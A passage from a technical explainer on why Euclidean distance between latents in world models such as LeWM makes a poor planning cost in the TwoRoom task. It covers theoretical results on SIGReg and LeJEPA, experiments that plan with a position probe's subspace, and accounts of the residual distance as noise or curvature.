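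$$\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = R + a^2 S, \qquad S = \lVert q - q' \rVert^2,$$

where $R$ comes from the unrelated coordinates. The difference between two independent standard normal numbers has variance 2, and its square has variance 8. So $R$ has variance $8(d_z - d_q)$ and $S$ has variance $8d_q$. Since $R$ and $S$ are independent, the covariance of the latent distance with the state distance is just $8a^2 d_q$, and the correlation between them is

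$$r = \frac{8a^2 d_q}{\sqrt{8(d_z - d_q + a^4 d_q)\cdot 8 d_q}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{d_z - d_q}{a^4 d_q}}}.$$

As $a$ shrinks, this goes to zero. The latents have not collapsed, because the other coordinates keep them well apart. Hu and colleagues choose $a$ below one, but the formula holds for larger scales as well. For a two-dimensional state in a 192-dimensional latent it gives:

| Scale $a$ of the state coordinates | State's share of the average squared distance | Correlation $r$ |
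|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26% | 0.03 |
| 0.76 | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| 1 (even latent) | 1.04% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.68 |
| 4.5 | 17.6% | 0.90 |

If the state's share falls from 1.04% to 0.6%, the correlation drops from 0.10 to 0.06.

The state's small share of the squared distance is a problem because the contribution from the unrelated coordinates varies much more. In the even latent, these 190 coordinates add 380 to the squared distance on average. If they added exactly 380 every time, the ranking of distances would depend only on the state. But their contribution has a standard deviation of about 39, compared with 4 for the state's. For two randomly drawn pairs of latents, the pair farther apart in state is also farther apart in the latent only about 53% of the time.

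The last row is more encouraging, with a correlation of 0.90 even though the state's share of the distance is less than a fifth. The state can set the order without dominating the distance because fluctuations in 190 independent coordinates partly average out.

All these numbers depend on the assumption that the rest of the latent is independent of the state, which can't be true in TwoRoom. The image depends only on the dot's position, so all 192 numbers in the latent are functions of the dot's two coordinates. The latent may still change along directions that a linear probe ignores as the dot moves, and those changes then add to the distance in a way that partly follows the state. Hu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happens. Over pairs of held-out TwoRoom frames, the rank correlation between latent distance and state distance was 0.41 for LeWM and 0.85 for DINO-WM. The LeWM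 figure is about four times what the formula gives for an even latent, but the comparison is rough because the formula is for the ordinary correlation.

LeWM's correlation on the other tasks was 0.52 for PointMaze, 0.18 for Reacher, 0.13 for PushT and 0.00 for Cube, even though probes recovered most of the state variables accurately. So the counterexample is better read as a proof of what can happen than as a model of any particular encoder. It also concerns random pairs of frames, whereas a planner compares candidates with the same starting state and goal.

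### Exact prediction leaves the distance open

A model that predicts every consequence of every action has to represent the environment's structure somehow. But Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that Euclidean distance need not reflect that structure.

They call a model *exact* if predicting from a state's latent always gives the latent of the true next state. With $f(s)$ for the latent of state $s$ and $\mathcal T$ for the environment's true dynamics, this means $p(f(s), a) = f(\mathcal T(s,a))$ for every state and action. Any exact model gives rise to many others:

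$$f_A(s) = A f(s), \qquad p_A(z, a) = A\, p(A^{-1}z,\, a).$$

The new predictor converts a latent back to the old coordinates, makes the forecast there, and converts the result to the new coordinates. Like the old predictor, it makes no errors over any number of steps.

Suppose two goals lie in different directions from a state in the latent space (formally, their displacements from the state are linearly independent). Some invertible matrix turns these displacements into unit steps along the first two axes. If we then stretch the first axis by a factor $k$, the first goal is $k$ times as far away as the second. Stretching the second axis instead reverses this ratio. Both models predict perfectly, but the nearer goal differs between them, and $k$ can be as large as we like.

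Sommer and Schilling say that latent distance may still be a good planning cost, but that we can't tell from predictive accuracy whether it is. They add a separate limit for environments with one-way moves. If one action leads from $s$ to $g$ and nothing leads back, the number of steps is one from $s$ to $g$ and infinite from $g$ to $s$, while Euclidean distance is the same in both directions.

In practice, training doesn't produce a random $A$. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained DINO-WM predictors on several frozen vision encoders and checked whether the same frames had the same nearest neighbours inside each predictor. Predictors built on different transformer encoders generally grew more alike during training, though one built on a convolutional network remained different. This is some evidence that learned geometry isn't arbitrary.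 But they measured the predictors' internal states, not the latents that enter the planning cost, and they found that the similarity was partly independent of planning success, so models can share a geometry that is poor for planning.

LeWM's loss has a second term, SIGReg, that restricts the choice of $A$ much more directly. SIGReg penalises the distribution produced by stretching one axis of a standard Gaussian. If a latent already satisfies SIGReg, the only linear changes that keep it that way are rotations and reflections, which preserve distance. SIGReg thus removes the freedom that Sommer and Schilling's proof relies on. Whether the resulting distance is the right one remains open.

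Kang and colleagues answer this for an encoder that is a linear map, possibly with a shift, from a state to a latent of the same dimension. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the state in the training data. If the latent varies equally in every direction, then $A\Sigma A^\top = sI$ for some $s > 0$, and rearranging gives

$$A^\top A = s\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

Latent distance therefore weights errors in the state by the inverse of the state's variance in training. Suppose that horizontal position had a standard deviation of 2 in the recorded episodes and vertical position a standard deviation of 1. A horizontal miss then counts a quarter as much as a vertical miss of the same length, only because horizontal position varied more in the data.

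If the planner can reach the goal exactly, the weighting does no harm, because every weighted distance is zero at the goal. The weighting matters when the planner can't reach the goal exactly and has to accept an error in one direction to reduce an error in another, as with TwoRoom's far goals. Kang and colleagues prove that, for a family of linear systems with Gaussian noise, training can drive prediction error towards zero while the planner keeps choosing suboptimal plans. The chosen plan's *regret*, which is how much worse it is than the best plan under the true objective, approaches a positive constant as the noise vanishes.

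They then tried a nonlinear encoder on a small two-dimensional system. Cutting the noise by a factor of 30 greatly reduced the prediction error, but normalised regret stayed near 0.16 over ten training runs, close to the 0.1607 for the inverse-covariance weighting. They built this system so that the two costs would disagree, so the size of the regret is weak evidence about other tasks.

### When latent distance is the right distance

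*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) derives conditions under which plain latent distance is exactly right for LeJEPA, the representation-learning method that introduced SIGReg. LeJEPA has no actions or predictor. It gives similar latents to two related views, such as nearby video frames, while SIGReg keeps the latents Gaussian.

In their idealised world, the true state $x$ consists of $N$ independent standard normal numbers. The state in the second view is

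$$x' = \rho x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the views resemble each other. The encoder receives only images of these states, which may scramble them in a complicated nonlinear way. Let $h$ be the overall map from true state to latent. Training minimises $\mathbb E\lVert h(x') - h(x)\rVert^2$ subject to $h(x)$ having a standard Gaussian distribution in $N$ dimensions. Klindt and colleagues prove that the minimum occurs exactly when $h(x) = Qx$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, that is, when the latent is a rotation or reflection of the true state.

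The proof splits each latent coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using a set of polynomials suited to the Gaussian. The linear part has correlation $\rho$ between the two views, the quadratic part $\rho^2$ and the cubic part $\rho^3$. With $\rho = 0.9$, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. The total variance is fixed, so putting any of it in a nonlinear part makes the views less alike and raises the loss. The encoder that minimizes the loss must therefore be linear, and the Gaussian constraint then requires the linear map to be orthogonal.

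The consequence for planning takes one line:

$$\lVert Qx_H - Qx_g \rVert = \lVert x_H - x_g \rVert .$$

Every action sequence has the same cost in the latent as in the true state, so the same sequence has the lowest cost in both. The full theorem covers any cost that doesn't change under rotation, including costs that accumulate over the sequence. *DSReg* (2026) points out that each latent coordinate may still mix several true variables. This matters for interpreting a single coordinate but doesn't affect the distance.

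This fits Kang and colleagues' result. If the true variables have unequal spreads, we can divide each by its standard deviation and apply the theorem to the rescaled state. Planning is then optimal for errors measured in standard deviations, which may not be the errors that matter for the task.

The guarantee requires several conditions to hold together. The state has to be Gaussian, and Klindt and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for no other distribution within their class of worlds. In TwoRoom, walls confine the dot's position to a bounded area, so it can't be Gaussian. The link between views has to be the simple linear one above, with the same $\rho$ for every variable, but an agent pursuing a goal doesn't generally move that way. Training also has to reach or nearly reach the optimum. Another theorem bounds the error when training falls short, but the bound contains the excess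 loss divided by $2\rho(1-\rho)$, which at $\rho = 0.95$ multiplies that loss by more than ten.

The planning theorem also takes the effects of actions in the latent space as given, but a real system has to learn them. Klindt and colleagues found that adding a predictor to the training objective made almost no difference to how well the latent recovered the state ($R^2$ of 0.989 without one and 0.988 with an MLP). They have no proof for the MLP case, because a flexible predictor could compensate for a distortion of the latent, much as one does in Sommer and Schilling's construction. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that training with actions can recover individual state variables if the images determine the state and the actions change it in sufficiently varied ways.

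Even when all the assumptions hold, an "optimal" plan is optimal only for the cost in the true state. Recovering the state exactly does not make distance in space a measure of reachability. In TwoRoom, straight-line distance ignores the wall, so a planner given the dot's exact coordinates could still steer it to the wall instead of the door.

Klindt and colleagues used Reacher, where the state is two joint angles, to test how much the theory's conditions matter. They trained one encoder on Gaussian samples that met those conditions and others on frames from recorded episodes. For the Gaussian samples, a linear fit between state and latent reached an $R^2$ of 0.95. For the recorded episodes, the $R^2$ of the fit from state to latent never exceeded 0.50, so much of the variation in the latent was not a linear function of the state. In the best of these runs, a linear probe from latent to state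 still recovered the two angles with $R^2$ of 0.80 and 0.78.

They then drew straight lines between start and goal latents and looked up the arm poses nearest to the points along each line. The resulting paths were about as direct as straight lines through the true joint angles with the Gaussian encoder, but longer with the encoder trained on episodes. This result supports the theory, but the experiment tested interpolation between latents, not a search over actions.

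### More latent dimensions than state dimensions

The theorems also assume that the latent has exactly as many dimensions as the state, but LeWM's latent has 192 dimensions and TwoRoom's state has two. In the best case, the extra dimensions would be constant and add nothing to any distance, so the latent would otherwise be a rotated copy of the state. SIGReg discourages this because it pushes every dimension toward a Gaussian distribution. The encoder can't fully satisfy SIGReg either, because a smooth function of two numbers traces out a two-dimensional surface, which can bend through 192 dimensions but can't fill them as a Gaussian cloud would.

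Klindt and colleagues' experiments produced both outcomes. In one experiment, they scrambled an eight-dimensional state with an invertible neural network and trained encoders with various numbers of outputs. With up to 16 outputs, the surplus dimensions collapsed, so the latent varied in only about eight directions. Linear fits from state to latent and from latent to state both had an $R^2$ near 0.99. With 32 and 64 outputs, some training runs lost one of the state variables altogether.

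In the other experiment, a two-dimensional state passed through a spiral-shaped distortion, and the encoder filled the extra latent dimensions with nonlinear functions of the state. A linear probe still recovered the state well, but a linear function of the state accounted for only 61–73% of the variation in the latent. The remaining variation counts fully toward the squared distance between latents, and the theorems do not guarantee that its contribution grows as two states move apart.

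Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, rely on Klindt and colleagues' theorem to interpret latent goal distance as a measure of how well an outcome matches the agent's preferences. They acknowledge that the theorem covers only a latent with as many dimensions as the state, and that LeWM is far outside that case. They note that making a large latent evenly Gaussian doesn't determine which of its directions carry the state, and they leave open whether the guarantee holds even approximately for such a latent. Klindt and colleagues' eight-dimensional experiment tested up to eight latent dimensions per state dimension, while LeWM on TwoRoom has 96.

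## Planning with only the directions a probe reads

LeWM's latent has 190 more dimensions than the state of TwoRoom, and none of the theorems covers that case. Li and colleagues studied it experimentally by finding the two latent directions that a position probe reads and making the planner measure distance only along those directions. They left the encoder, predictor and search unchanged. On a set of 40 hard cases, success rose from 1.7% to 90.8%.

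### Splitting the distance

A linear position probe for LeWM has a weight matrix $W$ with two rows of 192 numbers, one for horizontal and one for vertical position. The two rows span a plane in latent space, the *probe subspace*. If a latent moves at right angles to this plane, the probe's output stays the same.

Let $d = \hat z_H - z_g$ be the difference between a candidate's predicted final latent and the goal latent. The part of $d$ that lies in the probe subspace is $Pd$, where

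$$P = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W .$$

First, $W$ turns $d$ into two numbers, the horizontal and vertical errors that the probe decodes. The inverse then corrects for the lengths of the two rows of $W$ and any overlap between them, and $W^\top$ turns the result back into a vector of 192 numbers. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so $P^2 = P$.

The *residual* is what remains, $(I - P)d$. Multiplying out gives $W(I-P) = 0$, so the probe reads no position error from the residual. The two parts are at right angles, and the squared distance splits by Pythagoras' theorem:

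$$\lVert d \rVert^2 = \lVert Pd \rVert^2 + \lVert (I-P)d \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the latent had three coordinates and the probe read only the first two. A difference of (3, 4, 12) has a squared length of 9 + 16 + 144 = 169. The probe subspace contributes 25 of this, about 15%, and the residual contributes the other 144. The two parts add up to the full squared length for every candidate, so each can be used alone as a planning cost.

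### Planning with each part

Li and colleagues used three LeWM models trained from different random seeds. For each model, they fitted a ridge probe to 16,000 recorded frames and tested it on another 4,000. Each probe had an $R^2$ of 0.998 and a typical error of about 1.8 pixels. An attempt succeeds if the dot comes within 16 pixels of the goal, so the probes are easily accurate enough for the task.

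The goal is in the same room as the dot in 20 of the 40 cases and across the wall in the other 20. Both groups come from the same range of straight-line distances. The planner had 50 actions per attempt and used its standard TwoRoom settings. The table gives success rates for each of the four cost functions, including one that measures the distance between decoded positions.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean |
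|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full latent distance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Probe subspace only | 97.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Residual only | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Decoded position | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 94.2% |
| Subspace's share of the squared distance | 0.60% | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.60% |

Over the 120 attempts, planning with distance in the probe subspace succeeded 109 times, and planning with the full distance succeeded twice. The probe subspace accounts for 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance between predicted final latents and goal latents. If all 192 directions contributed equally, the subspace's two directions would account for 1.04%, so position contributes between half and two-thirds of an even share.

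The residual makes up more than 99% of the full distance, so the two distances probably rank most candidates in nearly the same order. The residual's failure is therefore less informative than the comparison between the full distance and the probe subspace.

Maes and colleagues had suspected either the dynamics model or the planning procedure. The intervention points to one part of the planning procedure, the cost. The subspace cost is computed from the same predicted latents as the full distance. The planner reached nine goals in ten with it, and could hardly have done so if those predictions had put the dot in the wrong place. The probe's $R^2$ couldn't show that the predictions were good enough, because it was measured on latents of real frames and the planner scores predicted ones. The search was also strong enough to find good plans once it had a better cost.

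The subspace cost does well even though half of the goals lie behind a wall that the cost doesn't take into account. The predictor learned from episodes in which the dot can't pass through the wall, so a candidate that heads straight for the goal should end at the wall in the rollout, while one that goes through the door can end closer to the goal. This only works if a 25-action candidate can get far enough past the door. The cost would probably still fail for a goal that required a long detour.

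LeWM's published success rate on TwoRoom is about 87%, which is compatible with the 1.7% here because the goals are different. Maes and colleagues placed their goals 25 steps ahead in a recorded episode, within reach of a single plan. Li and colleagues tested seven other LeWM checkpoints on 50 goals that were also 25 steps ahead, 34 of them in the same room as the start, and planning with the full distance reached 41 to 48 of them. The choice of cases matters too. With the full distance, the three models in the table succeeded in 52.5–57.5% of another 40 cases, which also had 20 goals in each room but did not match their distances. The success rate of LeWM's released weights fell from 84% to 8% on the same fifty episodes when Singh chose the goals differently, even though the second run allowed three times as many actions.

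### Overlapping episodes, more search and random directions

Li and colleagues split individual frames at random for the first probes, so a probe could have trained on frames from the episodes that supplied the starts and goals. They then refitted the probes without those episodes and ran the planner again. They also added a second set of 100 cases, in which the shortest walkable route to the goal is 120 to 205 pixels long.

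| Planning cost | 40 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full latent distance | 3.3% (4 of 120) | 6.3% (19 of 300) |
| Probe subspace only | 89.2% (107 of 120) | 92.7% (278 of 300) |
| Residual only | 1.7% (2 of 120) | 5.7% (17 of 300) |

The result hardly changed. On the episodes left out for the 100 cases, $R^2$ was still at least 0.9975. The full distance doesn't use a probe, yet it went from two successes to four on the 40 cases between the two experiments, so differences of one or two attempts mean little. The gap between the subspace and the full distance is far larger.

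A poor result with the full distance could also mean that the planner hadn't searched enough. Li and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 300 to 1,000 and the number of rounds from 10 to 20, so the planner scored 20,000 sequences per plan instead of 3,000. It still solved only one of the 40 cases (2.5%), though this was a cross-wall case and the default search had solved a same-room case. They tried this on only one of the three models, but there is no sign that more search would close the gap.

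Another possibility is that discarding 190 directions helps planning no matter which two remain. Li and colleagues don't report a random plane as a control, but *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* includes random subspaces with two or more dimensions. On TwoRoom, none gave a gain comparable to that of a subspace selected for how predictably the latent evolves along it.

There is also independent evidence from other models, though only for planning with decoded position. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tested this on goals 100 steps ahead. Success rose from 7 to 35 of 50 goals on the weights that the LeWM team released, and from 13 to 44 on Singh's own reproduction of LeWM. With decoded position, the planner reached every goal that it had reached with the full distance. For goals 25 steps ahead, where the reproduction already reached 47 of 50, decoded position made no real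 difference (46 of 50).

Singh also measured the reproduction's prediction error directly. At 75 steps ahead, three times as far as the planner looks, the error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The released model predicts less accurately, which may be why the new cost helped it less.

### Distance in the plane and distance in pixels

The probe-subspace cost and the decoded-position cost use the same probe, and it is easy to take them for the same thing. Write $e = Wd$ for the decoded error, a pair of numbers in pixels. Then

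$$\text{decoded position: } \lVert Wd \rVert^2 = e^\top e, \qquad \text{probe subspace: } \lVert Pd \rVert^2 = e^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} e .$$

Both depend on the candidate only through $e$, but they weight its two components differently. They are guaranteed to rank all candidates in the same order only if $WW^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the two rows of $W$ are perpendicular and have the same length.

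Suppose the rows are at right angles, but the horizontal row has length 10 and the vertical row has length 20. One candidate misses the goal by 30 pixels horizontally, and another misses by 40 pixels vertically.

| | 30 pixels off horizontally | 40 pixels off vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded position | $30^2 = 900$ | $40^2 = 1{,}600$ |
| Probe subspace | $(30/10)^2 = 9$ | $(40/20)^2 = 4$ |

The first candidate has the lower decoded cost, and the second has the lower subspace cost. A long row means the latent stores that coordinate at a small scale, so the probe needs large weights to recover it. The subspace cost keeps the encoder's scales, while the decoded cost converts both coordinates to pixels.

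An invertible linear change to the latent does not affect the decoded cost, because a refitted probe can undo it, but it can affect the subspace cost. This may be why decoded position gave similar results on all three models (92.5–95.0%) while the subspace ranged from 82.5% to 97.5%. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since the two costs differed by at most four cases out of 40 on any model.

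For diagnosing the failure, the subspace cost is the cleaner test. It introduces no new units and leaves distances within the plane exactly as the encoder made them. All it does is delete the other 190 directions. We can think of deletion as the extreme case of a weighted cost,

$$C_w = w\,\lVert Pd \rVert^2 + \lVert (I-P)d \rVert^2 .$$

The full distance has $w = 1$, the residual has $w = 0$, and the subspace cost is the limit as $w$ grows. At shares of 0.5–0.7%, $w$ would have to be between 140 and 200 for the two parts to contribute equally. A smaller weight might be enough. In the idealised latent of Hu and colleagues, where the other directions are independent of the state, latent distance correlated at 0.90 with state distance when the state's share was 17.6%. LeWM would need a $w$ of roughly 30 to 45 to reach that share. Li and colleagues tested only $w = 0$, $w = 1$ and the limit,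 so their experiment shows that the default weight is too low but not what weight would be enough.

Neither cost is a general solution, because fitting the probe requires frames with known positions, though Singh needed only 350 of them to fit an accurate probe. Li and colleagues use the two costs for diagnosis and propose a different repair, a *trajectory reachability model*, which learns a cost from the time gaps between recorded frames.

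### Position-related change in a single step

Li and colleagues also applied the same split to the change in the latent at each of the first ten steps of 8,302 recorded trajectories. The probe subspace accounted for 0.0110–0.0136% of the squared change, depending on the model. If the change were spread evenly across all dimensions, that share would be 77 to 95 times as large.

The share is also far smaller than the 0.5–0.7% for predicted final latents and goals. A linear probe's output changes in proportion to the dot's movement, so doubling the length of a move quadruples $\lVert Pd \rVert^2$. If the residual grew at the same rate, the subspace would have the same share for short and long moves. Its share is much smaller for short moves, so the residual must rise steeply at first and then level off. This fits what You and colleagues found when they placed the dot all over the arena and computed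 the full distance from each position to the goal. The full distance increased as the dot moved away from the goal, but stopped increasing farther out.

This may make distant goals especially hard. Early in the recorded trajectories, one step covered on average 6.5% of the remaining straight-line distance to the goal, compared with 18% late in them. When a plan covers only a small part of the route, the candidates differ little in how much progress they make, and unrelated changes in the latent can easily outweigh those differences. Li and colleagues present the measurements as consistent with this account. The measurements support little more than that, because they describe single steps in recorded episodes, while the planner compares endpoints 25 actions away, where the subspace has a larger share.

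The measurements also suggest that the residual carries some information about position. The full distance works for nearby goals, and more than 99% of it is residual on the cases Li and colleagues tested. If the residual were unrelated to position, the planner probably couldn't detect when it had reached a goal.

### Position outside the probe subspace

The intervention shows that the probe's two directions are enough for control, but not that position is stored only there. In TwoRoom, other directions must also carry position, because every number in the latent is a function of the dot's position.

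The probe subspace may leave out information that a linear probe could read. Suppose one latent coordinate records horizontal position almost exactly, and another records it mixed with a lot of other variation. A regression puts nearly all its weight on the first coordinate because the second adds little. The second coordinate then falls almost entirely in the residual, although a probe fitted to it alone would recover position fairly well.

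Li and colleagues' attribution test shows that a learned cost can use the residual. The network from their trajectory reachability model estimates how many steps apart two latents are. They used it to score 300 candidates for each of the 100 longer-distance cases. They then replaced each candidate's final latent with either $z_g + Pd$, which differs from the goal only within the probe subspace, or $z_g + (I-P)d$, which differs only in the residual. The probe decodes all the residual-only latents as exactly at the goal.

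The table shows the rank correlation between the network's scores and the true straight-line distances from the candidates' endpoints to the goal.

| Difference given to the network | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.615 | 0.539 | 0.583 |
| Probe subspace only | 0.569 | 0.228 | 0.325 |
| Residual only | 0.587 | 0.511 | 0.559 |

Removing the probe subspace barely affected the ranking. The truly best candidate also ranked, on average, within the top 5.7–9.1% of candidates, compared with 5.2–9.4% for the full input. So the residual contains enough information about position to order candidates, but plain distance in the residual makes little use of it, succeeding in only 1.7% of attempts on the 40 cases.

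The low scores for the probe subspace are harder to interpret. These directions encode position accurately, because the probe recovers it from them. But $z_g + Pd$ discards nearly all of the difference between the two latents, so it is probably unlike any input the network received in training, and the bad ranking may just reflect that. The residual-only latent is much closer to the original, so that half of the test is more trustworthy.

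The network's score responds somewhat to the probe's directions, but mostly to others. Li and colleagues computed the gradient of the score, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in each direction of the latent. The probe subspace accounted for 3.5–4.6% of the squared gradient, three to four and a half times its share if the gradient were spread evenly across all directions. Erasing the probe subspace to remove position from LeWM would leave much of the position information behind, in a form that another network could use.

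## What fills the rest of the distance

In Li and colleagues' models, more than 99% of the squared distance between a predicted endpoint and the goal lies outside the two directions that a position probe reads. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the rest. It may be noise that fills spare directions because the regularizer encourages variance in every direction (*dilution*). It may be more position information, stored in a curved form, so straight-line distance is reliable only between nearby states (*curvature*). Or it may be *other content*, such as a robot arm that takes up much of the image when the task depends on a small cube.

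### Where latent distance stops growing

Singh rendered recorded TwoRoom positions, encoded them with a reproduction of LeWM, and compared 7,140 pairs. No planning was involved.

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 | 0.668 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.182 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.115 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.104 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.122 |
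| 100–120 | 20.68 | −0.029 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 | falling |
| 150–300 | 19.93 | falling |

Even for pairs less than 20 units apart, latent distance averages more than three-quarters of its highest level. It levels off near 80 units and falls slightly beyond about 120, so a planner that starts far from the goal can lower its cost by moving farther away. The LeWM team's released weights behave almost the same way, with an overall correlation between latent and true distance of 0.388, compared with 0.426 for the reproduction. Sommer and Schilling also found that latent distance does not capture the distance to the goal in TwoRoom.

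At the plateau, the latents of two distant positions are about as far apart as two unrelated latents. Two independent draws from a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions are about $\sqrt{384} \approx 19.6$ apart. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) divides latent distance by this value and finds that the ratio for LeWM gets close to 1 after a short physical range.

SIGReg pushes towards such a plateau. If it succeeded completely, about 95% of random pairs of embeddings would be between 17.5 and 21.5 apart, so a goal 80 units away would be hard to distinguish from one 200 units away. The same plateau would appear whether the encoder reached the Gaussian shape by adding noise or by bending position through many dimensions, so the plateau alone isn't enough to tell dilution from curvature.

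The plateau helps explain why published success rates vary so much. In Singh's earlier reproduction study, moving the goal from 25 to 100 steps ahead cut success with the released weights from 84% to 14%, even with three times as many actions. Without the extra actions, success was 12%, and the planner finished an average of 122.5 units from the far goals, compared with 111.1 for random actions. Singh's own model failed on 37 of 50 far goals, and in 26 of those failures the dot ended farther from the goal than it had started.

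These far goals are unusual because episodes stop at 101 frames, so only the 6,056 that ran to the limit contain a goal 100 steps ahead. The policy that collected the data had reached its own target in only 91 of those episodes. Singh picked 110 far goals in the dot's own room and matched each with a goal across the wall at almost the same straight-line distance. A controller that knew the true positions reached every one, so the goals are reachable.

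With Singh's best-predicting model, the planner reached 14.5% of same-room goals and 20.9% of cross-wall goals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Distant goals were therefore hard for this model even with no wall in the way. Results from an earlier model had suggested that the wall was the obstacle, with 79.1% of same-room goals reached against 40.0% of cross-wall goals, but the gap shrank to 74.5% against 61.8% once Singh corrected the scale of the actions. Singh concludes that an effect measured on one trained model shouldn't be taken for a property of the method.

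### Noise in the spare directions

SIGReg requires variance in every direction, which Zhao and colleagues consider too strong a bias for tasks with few underlying variables. Jang and Ryoo go further in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* and argue that noise fills the directions that carry no signal. They look for those directions by examining how latents change over time.

Their model treats a sequence of latents as a Gaussian process in which the next latent depends only on the current one,

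$$z' = Az + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \Sigma).$$

If SIGReg has done its work, $z$ and $z'$ both have the identity matrix as their covariance. The covariance of $Az + \eta$ is $AA^\top + \Sigma$, so

$$\Sigma = I - AA^\top .$$

$A$ also determines how much noise there is in each direction. A direction that $A$ multiplies by 0.9 keeps 81% of its variance from one step to the next, and noise supplies the other 19%. A direction that $A$ multiplies by 0.1 keeps 1%, so it is almost entirely unpredictable.

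Jang and Ryoo fit $A$ by least squares to latents from recorded episodes, without using the actions. They also require $AA^\top = A^\top A$, which makes $A$ a *normal* matrix. This condition keeps the same directions in the same order of predictability over any number of steps; without it, the most predictable directions over one step could differ from those over ten. A direction with factor $r$ then has noise $1 - r^{2t}$ after $t$ steps. The planner measures distance only along the $k$ most predictable directions.

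In TwoRoom, the fitted noise was closer to 1 than to 0 in most of the 192 directions. A linear probe recovered position with a mean $R^2$ of 0.83 from eight of the most predictable directions, compared with 0.07 from eight random directions. Restricting the distance to predictable directions improved planning a lot on TwoRoom and two point mazes, where random subspaces gave no comparable gain.

Random subspaces matched the full distance on most tasks with only a small number of directions. Random projections roughly preserve relative distances whatever the coordinates encode, so planning in a large enough random subspace should succeed and fail in about the same places as planning with the full distance. This explanation is simpler than Jang and Ryoo's interpretation that the latent carries a great deal of irrelevant information.

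Dilution has some theoretical support. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (2026) constructs a 512-dimensional example in which the Gaussian penalty selects variation that changes independently between two related views. This can happen only if the images contain such variation.

Singh placed the dot at recorded positions in TwoRoom, rendered the scene again, and found no pixel difference from the recorded frames. The dot's position therefore determines the image, which determines the latent. If 190 of the latent's 192 directions held independent noise, two latents for the same position would be about 19.5 apart. Singh measured a median distance of 0.01 between the latents of recorded and re-rendered frames, while neighbouring latents in the data were typically 2.43 apart.

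So neither ordinary noise nor unrelated scene content can account for the TwoRoom residual. Jang and Ryoo's residual is the change that a single linear map fails to predict when it isn't given the action. It includes the effects of the missing actions and can include nonlinear functions of position.

Jang and Ryoo also trained TwoRoom models with other regularizers, and one with no regularizer, which avoided collapse by blocking the gradient through the prediction target. Planning with plain distance reached 52% of goals 50 steps ahead on this model, compared with 60% for LeWM, and Jang and Ryoo's projection didn't improve on it. Plain distance can evidently fail even when no term in the loss requires variance in every direction. The 52% itself means little, because they tuned the models to have similar success rates under plain distance. Kang and colleagues did find evidence for dilution.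 When they let the Gaussian target have unequal variances, planning was better than LeWM's in four environments.

### Position on a bent surface

You et al. start from the same fact, that two numbers determine a TwoRoom image, and propose that the latents lie near a curved two-dimensional surface. If so, two latents can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like two spots on a crumpled sheet of paper. Straight-line distance is accurate within a small, nearly flat patch, but not across folds.

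To map the planner's distance, they placed the dot at each of 1,882 positions on a four-pixel grid, encoded each image, and computed its squared distance to a goal latent. The resulting maps have a steep-sided basin around the goal, but the latent distance is also low in some regions far away. In three failed attempts that they mapped, the dot got stuck at positions where the latent distance was among the lowest 5%, 30% and 3% of the map, though it was still 93, 109 and 83 pixels from the goal by the shortest walkable route.

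For one of these goals, the rank correlation between the cost and the length of the shortest route was 0.91 for positions within 12 pixels of the goal and −0.17 over the whole arena. An attempt counts as a success once the dot is within 16 pixels of the goal, so for this goal the cost ordered positions well only after the dot had arrived. Other goals are probably easier, since the planner reached about 90% of goals 25 steps ahead.

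Prediction errors can't be the main cause. You and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, so that every candidate's final latent was exact. With plain distance, success fell slightly, from 92% to 84% for goals 25 steps ahead and from 24% to 19% for goals 75 steps ahead. In the 16 failures at 25 steps, the latent distance first rose along a straight line from where the dot stopped to the goal, and dropped below its starting value only close to the goal. With the learned predictor, the planner had solved 11 of these 16 cases, possibly because the predictor's errors made the latent distance after a move towards the goal seem smaller than it was.

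They then tried to recover a map of the arena from the 192-dimensional latents. Isomap links each latent to its nearest neighbours, measures distances along the links, and places the points in a plane so that the distances between them match. t-SNE and UMAP also build on nearest neighbours. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the latents onto the two directions of greatest variance, and metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) tries to preserve every straight-line distance. The table gives the rank correlation between distances in each map and distances in the arena.

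| Method | What it preserves | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | Neighbours | 0.92 |
| t-SNE | Neighbours | 0.83 |
| Isomap | Distances along links between neighbours | 0.81 |
| PCA | Directions of greatest variance | 0.52 |
| MDS | All straight-line distances | 0.32 |

The first three methods unfold the two rooms into a recognisable plan, while PCA and MDS fold the arena onto itself. This result is hard to reconcile with independent noise, which would make a latent's nearest neighbours nearly arbitrary. In a separate planning test, following short links between recorded latents worked much better than joining the same latents by straight lines.

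SIGReg does nothing to prevent such folds. Wang and colleagues point out that it constrains only the overall distribution of the latents, not how much the encoder stretches or squeezes a small region. SIGReg may even encourage folding, because a heavily folded sheet can match a Gaussian distribution more closely than a flat one.

### How a bent latent can look noisy

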